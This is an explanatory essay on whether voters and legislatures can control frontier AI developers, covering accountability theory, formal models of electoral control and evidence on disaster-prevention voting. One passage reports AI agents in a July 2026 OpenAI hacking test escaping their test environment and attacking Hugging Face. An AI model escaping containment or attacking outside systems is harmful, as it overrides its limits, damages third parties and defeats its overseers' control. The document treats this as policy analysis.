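# Whether elections and legislatures can hold AI development to account

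## What it means for elected government to hold AI developers to account

In a representative democracy, citizens elect legislators and, in some countries, a president. These officials make laws and direct the ministries and agencies that apply them to private companies, including frontier AI developers. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most are American, so the US Congress and the American states matter more for controlling them than legislatures elsewhere. However, the European Union has a law on such models in force, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

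Voters can reach the managers of AI companies only through officials. An election can remove a senator who ignored AI, but the managers who decide what to train next keep their jobs whatever the result. The nearest thing to an exception came in November 2026, when American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Those measures restrict the buildings that house the computers but do not govern the models.

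### The chain from voter to company

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation, in which each group entrusts power to the next. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability*, compared 17 West European parliamentary democracies and divided the chain into four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at election time. The United States differs because its voters also choose the president, who does not need the confidence of Congress to stay in office.

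For AI, the chain of accountability needs one more link, from the executive body to the company. Ministers hold delegated power and can lose it for poor judgement alone, whereas a company's power doesn't come from voters and it owes a regulator only what the law requires. If it behaves recklessly without breaking a rule, the regulator has few grounds to act. Voters' control over AI companies therefore depends heavily on what legislators wrote into law before a problem arose.

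| Who asks | Who must answer | What the asker can demand | Penalty for a bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | Legislators; in the US, also the president | A defence of their record at election time | Loss of office |
| Legislature | Ministers and agency heads | Testimony, documents, reasons for decisions | Smaller budgets, changed law, blocked decisions; in parliamentary systems, loss of office |
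| Legislature | Company | Testimony and documents | Bad publicity, the prospect of new law |
| Executive body | Company | Whatever the law lists, such as documents or access to a model | Fines, orders to correct, removal from the market |

The European Union's AI Act provides examples for the bottom row. It gives enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand technical documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Without such a law, a legislature questioning a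 company has much less to threaten it with.

### Accountability and the four degrees of control

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word often means little more than good behaviour. A penalty need not follow, but it must be possible. Openness alone does not meet the definition, because a company can publish a great deal without anyone having the right to question it.

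In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skill at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that operate computers on their own to complete a task) found an unknown flaw in the test environment, got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, as 高 reported. A blog post informs the public, but the company decides what goes into it. By October the Commission had judged the voluntary statements of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins of its own, to be insufficient and had demanded more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That demand required the companies to answer to a public authority. It was still uncertain whether they would face a sanction, which depended on when in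 a model's life the AI Act begins to apply.

Control is broader than accountability. Bovens points out that a government can also direct conduct through orders, financial incentives and rules set in advance, none of which requires anyone to explain anything. An authority's powers over an AI developer fall into four degrees, from the latest and narrowest to the earliest and broadest.

The lowest degree of accountability is *punishing after harm*. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, a court could make the developer pay damages. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would create grounds for lawsuits over this kind of hacking. The next degree is *stopping work under way*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a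 model, or its use of one, if the Secretary finds that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted by Crowell & Moring).

The third degree is *setting conditions beforehand*, which means a company has to satisfy a rule before anyone is harmed. Since 2 December 2026 a company may not offer in the EU an image generator that foreseeably produces intimate pictures of real people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent that result. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to meet this test. The highest degree is *choosing the direction of development*, which means deciding what kinds of AI a society builds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release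 of systems that meet its definition of superintelligence and would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. A legislature would have more of this kind of control if it also decided which systems to build instead.

Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the consequences an actor may face, so his definition of accountability covers the two lower degrees fairly comfortably. The two higher degrees require something more, and the dispute about elections and AI is mostly about whether voters can get it.

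### What moves officials, and what officials can use

Much of the pressure that elections put on officials comes from *retrospective voting*, in which people vote for or against incumbents based on how things went during their term. These voters don't need an opinion on AI policy. If they lose their jobs or the power fails, they blame whoever was in charge.

Elections can also work through voters' choice of representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between sanction and selection. Under the sanction model, representatives' goals differ from their voters' goals, so voters must watch them and reward or punish them. Under the selection model, voters pick people who already have their own reasons to do what the voters want. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*,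 suggested that parliamentary systems may be well suited to picking good agents but are less certain to correct misconduct once those agents hold power.

*Salience* is how much an issue affects a person's vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. Someone may want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices. An official who knows this can ignore that person's opinion on AI with little risk of losing their vote.

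Legislators seldom supervise companies themselves. They use *delegation*, giving an executive body the power to make or apply rules, usually because it has more expertise and can act faster than a parliament. But delegation may blur who is responsible. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model elections in which, under some conditions, a politician gains plausible deniability with voters by handing a decision to an expert bureaucrat.

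*Legislative oversight* is the use of hearings, document demands and inquiries to examine executives or companies. Legislatures can compel cooperation with a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over papers. Democrats in Congress plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents in 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Where a public authority could step in

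A frontier developer's work has three main stages. In training, the company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model on thousands of specialised chips, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. During internal use, which follows training or overlaps with it, staff test the model and use it for the company's own code and research, sometimes including research that leads to the next model. At release, the company offers the model to customers or publishes it for anyone to download.

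An authority could intervene at any of these points. Before and during training, it can restrict chips or building permits, or it can impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. The FRONTIER Act does the latter, as did HB 286, a Utah bill. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number of arithmetic steps in a training run (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

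Internal use of AI is harder for outsiders to see than release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power explicitly covers internal use, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, wants to add audits and disclosure rules that cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human work. Governments have long regulated other products at release, where an authority can refuse or withdraw market access without entering the laboratory.

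The attack on Hugging Face happened before release, so it is unclear whether the EU can punish anyone for it. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, and some legal specialists think the Act did not apply to the attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took another view, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no sanction. If the official's reading is rejected, the Act will not cover one of the clearest cases of harm so far, because it was designed around release.

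### Two opposed answers

One school of thought holds that elected bodies can only react to AI. Voters judge what they have lived through, so a prevented catastrophe gives them nothing to judge. A rule that prevents one meets immediate industry opposition and may delay benefits, and the legislator behind it cannot prove afterwards that it was needed. Bovens calls accountability retrospective in nature. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, accepts that policy-makers may anticipate being held to account but still concludes that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the event. The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said of a proposed three-year freeze on state rules that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Some of the harms people fear from AI might also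 be too large for any later punishment to repair. On this view, elections provide the first degree of control, sometimes the second, and rarely anything higher.

The opposite answer relies on officials looking ahead. In what Mansbridge calls anticipatory representation, representatives act on what they think voters will reward at the next election, regardless of what they promised at the last one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this challenges the idea that accountability is mainly backward-looking. Bovens concedes much of this, observing that many actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it, so judgement after the fact influences rules made before it. If that is right, a legislature may set conditions on AI developers without any politician first losing a seat over AI. We could then infer little from seeing few politicians punished, since it could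 mean either that the threat works or that voters do not care.

Both camps can agree about how voters behave but differ over what officials expect. Fear of the voters leads an official to act early only if he or she thinks that the harm will arrive while there is still a seat to lose, that voters will trace it to a failure to act, and that they will care more about it than about other issues. Selection can avoid these conditions, since a legislator who already believes in preventing AI disasters doesn't need the threat of losing office to act.

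Neither answer fully fits what legislatures have done so far. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but the superintelligence ban came two months after the Hugging Face attack, as the first school would predict. But legislators do sometimes act before a disaster. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law the same year, and Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent in early 2026. These efforts do not always last. The Utah bill died after the White House opposed it, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced its law with one that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements. None of these cases shows that legislators acted early because they feared voters.

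### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted that one would pass within a year. Several states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, have their own AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to override such laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. In the EU, the AI Office has held its enforcement powers since 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first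 requests for information*. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new US Congress, which begins work in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers and a Republican president still in office.

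## Models of how voters control officials, applied to AI risk

Whether fear of voters can make an official act early on AI depends on what the official expects to gain and lose by acting early. Economists and political scientists study this question with formal models, assuming a few things about what officials want and what voters can see, then working out how each side would behave.

### The threat of losing office

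In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) imagined a country where all citizens want the same amount of public spending. The officeholder wants more, because some of the excess comes back to her, for instance as campaign contributions from government contractors or a promise of future employment. Voters can't write the budget, but they can set a limit and re-elect her only if she stays under it.

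She can take as much as possible now and lose the next election, or hold back and return for another term. Write R for the most she could take in one term, r for what she takes if she respects the limit, S for her salary, w for what she would earn outside politics, and d for the value today of one unit of income next term. Holding back costs her R − r now. Losing office costs her R + S − w next term. She therefore holds back only if

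R − r < d × (R + S − w)

Voters do best by tightening the limit until the two sides are almost equal. If R is 100, her salary matches outside pay and d is 0.8, they must still let her take 20. If they demand more restraint, she takes the 100 and leaves. Longer terms lower d because the reward for good behaviour comes later, and at d = 0.6 voters must let her take 40. An official in her last term cannot be re-elected, so she takes everything. The American president in December 2026 is in that position because the Constitution bars him from being elected again, although his party still faces elections. Barro suggested that pensions or later appointments arranged by the party might restrain such officials.

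In Ferejohn's (1986) *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, voters have a harder task because they observe only how well they fared, which depends on the official's effort multiplied by luck. They set a threshold, re-elect anyone whose results reach it, and ignore campaign promises because nothing obliges a winner to keep them. The official sees how lucky the term will be before deciding how hard to work. She does just enough to reach the threshold, unless luck is so bad that reaching it would take more effort than the office is worth, in which case she does nothing and accepts defeat. In Ferejohn's simplest case, where every degree of luck is equally likely, the best fixed threshold gets officials to try in only half of their terms. If the office is more valuable, voters can demand better results in those terms, up to a point, but officials don't try more often.

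Ferejohn found that control is even weaker with only two parties, because the loser can expect to return to office as soon as the other party does badly. Voters lose control entirely if each judges the official by their own share of the benefits. The official then needs to satisfy only a bare majority, so voters outside that majority lower their demands to get in, and this continues until nobody demands anything. Voters can avoid this by judging the official on how the country as a whole has done. That may be difficult with AI, because its gains and losses fall unevenly. Someone who owns technology shares and someone who has lost a job to automation will judge the same policy differently, and an official who has neglected safety can seek support from those who have gained.

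### What prevention is worth to an official

Suppose that an official can cut the chance of an AI disaster during her term from 2% to 1%, at a personal cost c. The cost might be lost donations, a quarrel with party leaders or time taken from other work. Keeping her office is worth 100 units to her. Let s be the chance that a disaster shows before the next election, and b the chance that voters then blame her and remove her. The effort pays only if

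0.01 × s × b × 100 > c

or, more simply, if s × b is greater than c. With s and b both at 0.5, the most she will pay is 0.25.

Because the office is worth 100, one unit equals one percentage point of re-election chance. This official will refuse to back a safety rule that lowers her chance of re-election by more than a quarter of a point, and a modest advertising campaign against her could lower it further than that. Harm to everyone else enters the condition only to the extent that a worse disaster makes voters angrier. If a disaster would do a million units of harm to society, cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 units of expected harm, but she would still accept a loss of no more than 0.25 units.

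| Situation | s | b | Most the official will pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every disaster shows in time and voters always blame her | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The harm builds up slowly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| She is one legislator among hundreds, so blame is spread thinly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| She is retiring | any | any | 0 |

Her limit depends heavily on her own estimate of the risk. It rises tenfold, to 2.5, if she thinks the effort would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but would only double if voters were certain to blame her. Advocates of AI safety rules may therefore gain more by convincing officials that the danger is large than by making voters less forgiving.

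So far, the model has assumed that voters treat careful and careless officials alike after a disaster. Suppose instead that an inquiry can tell them apart and that voters excuse the official who tried. The careless official then expects to lose 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5, and the careful one expects to lose nothing, so the limit doubles to 0.5. But an official who set up a licensing scheme for AI models may get more blame when a licensed model causes harm than one who did nothing about AI. If voters were certain to remove her in that case, her expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 100, or 0.5. This is the same as the careless official's, so she would gain nothing from her effort.

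Disasters can change votes even when voters don't blame the incumbent for causing them. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), argue that a shock can change how rational people vote just by changing what they can learn about an incumbent. A flood, for example, shows a town for the first time how its mayor handles an emergency. So b need not be small just because AI companies, rather than politicians, cause the disaster.

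### Disasters that no election can correct

The example assumes that an ordinary election follows the disaster. If only a fraction q of possible disasters would leave elections working, the limit becomes q × s × b, and when q is zero the voters' threat has no effect. The official may still want to prevent the disaster, because she would lose her office and perhaps her life along with everyone else. This motive can be stronger than the electoral one. If a disaster that strikes before the election is certain to end her career, and s is still 0.5, prevention is worth 0.5 to her even without counting her life. But voters did not create this motive and cannot strengthen it, and an official who thinks the danger is imaginary will not have it.

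Harm can also be irreversible while elections carry on as normal. If a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, voters can remove the officials who allowed it, but the next government cannot recall the copies. The threat of removal still gives officials as much reason for care beforehand as it did in the starting case. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose only one term's results after a bad term and can then start again with someone else. When the harm can't be undone, they must rely on the incentive officials had before the first disaster, which was worth 0.25 to an official whose seat was worth 100.

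### Choosing better officials

Ferejohn assumed that all candidates have the same abilities and motives, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to remove an incumbent who performs badly. James Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), argued that this threat stops being credible once voters think that candidates differ. On election day, a sensible voter wants whoever will perform better from then on. If the incumbent did badly but still looks better than the challenger, removing her as punishment hurts the voter. Her record matters only as evidence of what sort of official she is. Fearon thought that his account fitted public attitudes better, since many voters like term limits, which make little sense if the hope of re-election is what keeps officials honest.

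Rare disasters provide very little of this evidence. A voter might think an official is equally likely to be careful, which keeps the risk of disaster at 1% per term, or careless, which leaves it at 2%. One term without a disaster would raise the voter's confidence that the official is careful from 50% to about 50.3%, and it would take 40 such terms to reach 60%. A single disaster would lower it from 50% to 33%, but only after the harm had happened. To select officials who will prevent AI disasters, voters need evidence other than whether disasters occur. They could learn more from how a legislator responded to the Hugging Face attack than from decades without a disaster.

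Selection and sanction don't always conflict. As Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) point out, a voter who removes a bad performer does both at once if good officials are the ones who work hard without being threatened. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a series of elections in which some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists who may shirk. When incentives are hard to provide, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, but selection still produces good results in the long run. Relying on the long run is a problem with AI, because voters may get only a few more elections before developers build the systems that people worry about most.

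Even so, selection can bring about the two higher degrees of control without any electoral reward worth more than c.

### One vote for many issues

Voters can only select officials for their views on AI if those views affect how people vote. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) explains how policy on a minor issue can stay far from what most people want. If 70% of voters want stricter AI rules but nearly all of them vote on taxes, a candidate with the popular position on taxes can oppose AI rules to please donors and lose almost no votes. In a separate vote on AI, the stricter rules would pass easily.

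A citizens' initiative, in which voters decide a single question, provides that separate vote. The data-centre measures that American voters passed in November 2026 show that it can work for one part of the AI industry. But only about half the states allow initiatives and the United States has no national equivalent, so voters cannot use one to set federal rules for training or releasing models. Besley and Coate suggested another way to separate issues in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). When a governor appoints the people who regulate electricity companies, voters' views on electricity have little effect because they judge the governor on many other issues too. If voters elect the regulators instead, candidates have to campaign mainly on electricity. Besley and Coate found that states with elected regulators had policies more favourable to consumers, but no AI regulator is currently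 elected.

Bundling can protect an incumbent even after a disaster that everyone saw. In *Race, Politics, and Punishment*, Leeson and Sobel examined the incumbent's victory in the 2006 New Orleans mayoral election, the first after Hurricane Katrina. They found some sign that voters punished poor performance, but other considerations in the same vote outweighed that effect. This suggests that 0.5 may be a generous value for b. But a small group that votes on a single issue can give that issue weight out of proportion to the group's size, as List and Sturm found for environmental policy in US states.

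### Popular policies and invisible ones

Voters who can't judge officials by results may judge them by their policies, which gives officials a reason to choose whatever looks right to voters. *Leadership and Pandering* (Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, 2001) models an executive who knows more than voters about which of two policies will work. Voters lean towards one of the policies, and they want to keep executives who are well informed. If the executive picks the unpopular policy and voters see it succeed before the election, they think better of her. If the election comes before the results, her choice looks like bad judgement. In a close race she may therefore choose the popular policy even if she knows it is wrong. AI safety rules are especially exposed to this problem because voters can't see their success even after the election.

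Pandering could lead officials to regulate AI too much in some areas and too little in others. An official whose voters distrust AI can please them by blocking a data centre while neglecting the testing of models inside companies, which few voters have heard of.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole compared three ways to make a public decision: voters decide by referendum, a politician facing re-election decides, or a "judge" whom voters cannot remove decides. Their officials want to stay in office but also care about leaving a legacy. If politicians want office enough, they pander to voters, which judges have no reason to do. Maskin and Tirole found the judge most useful when the public is badly informed, when learning the right answer is expensive and when the consequences of a decision appear slowly. Deciding whether a frontier model is safe to train or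 release fits this description well. However, voters cannot remove a judge who has bad aims. The FRONTIER Act, described earlier, would not create such an official, because it gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that disaster prevention can be weak even when voters are rational and think ahead. In the model, politicians know more about their own motives than voters do. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect them at very high rates anyway. They would even punish an incumbent who spent more.

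Voters may distrust a large prevention budget because, if no disaster follows, they cannot tell whether an honest official saw a real danger or a dishonest one sent money to friends. Costly AI rules raise a similar suspicion. Licensing might protect the public, or it might protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, and voters cannot easily check which. However, voters in general may not react this badly to prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a study using surveys and election results, found strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them.

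### Opinions that an opponent could arouse

The most important reply to this pessimism comes from the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), he argued that legislators consider opinions that voters do not yet have. Before a vote, a careful legislator asks what her constituents would think if they learned of the issue. An opponent could later search her record for decisions that look bad in hindsight, so she avoids decisions that could be used against her. The public then influences the outcome without having noticed the issue. If Arnold is right, voters' inattention to an issue does not prove that they have no control over it.

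*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives the example of an American sugar subsidy that costs each person $5.75 a year and brings the industry $1.5 billion. No sensible voter would spend more than $5.75 worth of effort learning about it, but the same chapter notes, citing Arnold, that the opposing party has its own reasons to tell voters about such policies for free. Selling this kind of favour may therefore be riskier for a politician than it looks.

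Arnold's argument implies that b in the worked example should reflect how voters would react after a disaster, once an opponent had made the case against the incumbent. A poll showing that few people vote on AI today would therefore understate b. Still, b cannot exceed 1, so even an official who is sure of being attacked will give up at most one unit to prevent the disaster.

The argument is stronger when an opponent can attack a vote before anything has gone wrong, because the official's expected loss then no longer depends on a one-point change in the risk of disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an opponent attacks her vote against safety testing, and that the attack would lower her chance of re-election by five points. Her expected loss is 0.5 points, twice what she was willing to accept in the starting case. That could be enough to make her support imposing conditions on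 AI developers in advance, the third degree of control.

Arnold pointed out that voters can hold a legislator responsible for an outcome only if they notice it, connect it to a government decision and see that their own representative contributed. A recorded vote on a named bill makes the last step easy. But most bills die without a final vote, and a legislator who never had to vote on AI has little to defend. Fox and Jordan's model of deniability suggests that delegation can also hide responsibility.

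An opponent must also want to make the attack. If both candidates rely on the same donors or hold the same position on AI, neither gains by raising the issue. Ferejohn assumed that incumbents and challengers do not collude, which he thought plausible when there are many challengers. It is less plausible when two parties share most of the money and the seats. Opponents can also accuse a legislator who voted for AI rules of driving jobs abroad. In Arnold's model, legislators avoid whichever vote would look worse in an advertisement, which could be the vote for safety rules or the vote against them.

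One could test the argument by comparing legislators. If it is right, those in competitive seats should be more careful about AI than those who are retiring, and all of them should be more careful on recorded votes than on decisions nobody can trace. Inaction alone does not show whether the argument is right, because legislators have reason to do nothing both when they fear no attack and when they have calculated that voters would take their side.

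### What the models leave open

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is useful when the conclusion is surprising, as it sometimes is. Gailmard and Patty's result means that weak prevention doesn't prove that voters are foolish. The worked example shows that a huge disaster may give an official only a tiny incentive to prevent it. But neither model includes measurements of s, b or c for any real politician. Aruoba and colleagues try to measure the effects of discipline and selection by fitting a model to data on officials in office. Researchers can't do the same for officials who prevented AI disasters, because there is no record of past AI disasters to use for comparison.

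Even with better numbers, some uncertainty would remain. Kartik and colleagues find that, in some conditions, the same assumptions can lead either to sustained effort by politicians or to some shirking that continues indefinitely, depending on what voters and politicians expect of each other. In most of these models, officials also have narrow motives. A senator who cares about her grandchildren may accept a cost far above 0.25, so the example is a better guide to what elections add than to what she will do.

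### If states no longer depend on their citizens

All these models assume that an official who loses an election leaves office, and that her successor can make the government act for the voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question how long these assumptions would hold if AI replaced most human work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need human labour and thought to function. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, whoever wins the election. If AI did most of the work, the state could rely on taxes on AI profits instead and would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented.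 Elections might still be held, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

The process can happen without a sudden takeover. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. As wages shrink relative to profits, companies have more money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice this and still fail to stop it, because the institutions they would use to resist would also depend less and less on people.

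Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. Most do no paid work and many pay little tax on earnings, but politicians court them because they vote. A defender could answer that pensioners live in a state that depends on other citizens' work, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

Oil states come closest to a real test of what happens when governments don't need taxpayers, since they can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This evidence gives some reason to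 worry about states that stop needing taxpayers, but it doesn't show that elections in established democracies would stop working. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, and very capable AI might do much of that work too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while most jobs still need people, states will still depend on their citizens. The historical figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite show no decline in this dependence so far, as labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Their argument is therefore about a future loss of voters' power. If that loss is coming, voters will find it easier to get binding rules on AI before it happens, while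 governments still rely on their work and taxes.

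## How voters have treated prevention and disaster in other fields

Nobody has measured how voters treat a politician who helps to prevent an AI disaster. But floods, hurricanes and epidemics have struck often enough to compare what politicians did about them with how people then voted. Researchers have used these comparisons to estimate some of the rewards and penalties that the models do not quantify.

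### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either in the three years before the vote. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so counties that flood often or that always vote Republican don't distort the result.

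Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote took roughly $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the data are good enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

Preparedness still saved a lot of money. In the county data, 1% more preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so that reduction is worth about $49 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and wear. Their figures imply that the saving in a single cycle could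 plausibly be from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, so even the low end exceeds the cost. These savings are averages, and the next project would probably save less than those already built. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Short memories don't seem to explain why voters treat relief and preparedness so differently, because relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Confusion about which president deserves credit for a slow project doesn't seem to explain it either, because voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief that met shared needs, such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether preparedness payments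 to individuals would win votes, because only 0.4% of preparedness money took that form.

This is discouraging for AI safety rules, which offer everyone a little protection but no money. Voters will probably reward a legislator more for funding payments to workers displaced by AI than for funding the testing of models.

Voters may respond better to prevention they can see. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under its Project Impact programme, which worked through local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties with these grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint, since the counties may have differed in other ways. They also mention that the government spent heavily, and perhaps too heavily,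 on airport security after the attacks of September 2001 because every passenger sees it.

### How long voters remember

Prevention could still win a politician votes if voters remembered a good policy until they saw it work. The German government's response to a flood gives some idea of how long voters remember. In August 2002, about a month before a federal election, the river Elbe flooded parts of eastern Germany. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats were behind in the polls. His government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, the largest in German history for a natural disaster.

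*How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) compares the 29 flooded electoral districts with the rest of the country. Support for the Social Democrats had changed similarly in both groups between 1994 and 1998, so a later difference can reasonably be attributed to the flood. In 2002 the party's share in the flooded districts was 7.1 points higher than it would otherwise have been. About 2 points of this gain remained in 2005, and by 2009 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The reward may have decided the 2002 election, since Schröder's coalition won only four seats more than it needed.

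Bechtel and Hainmueller regard these figures as an upper limit, because the aid was very large, arrived just before the vote and obviously came from the government. A safety rule for AI has none of these advantages. If gratitude for €7.1 billion in aid disappears within seven years, a legislator who passes an AI law in 2027 can't expect much credit if it prevents a disaster in 2035.

Voters' fear of another disaster fades too. In January 2005 experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit from most of the spending. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing levees,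 pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real decline was probably smaller than it looks.

Fading interest can weaken prevention even after a government has committed to it. Healy and Malhotra recall that Hurricane Betsy, which hit New Orleans in 1965, led the federal government to expand its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

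### When voters do support prevention

Voters show more enthusiasm for prevention in surveys than in elections. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found support for candidates who pursue it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino. They found that Americans who lived with frequent disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than those who rarely saw one, and that opposition came from missing information and misconceptions.

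These findings are compatible with the county data. Survey respondents learn about a prevention policy just before they judge it, while most voters have probably never heard of a nearby flood project. Voters may like prevention but not reward it because they don't hear about it. If so, advertising by a candidate or campaign group could change how they vote.

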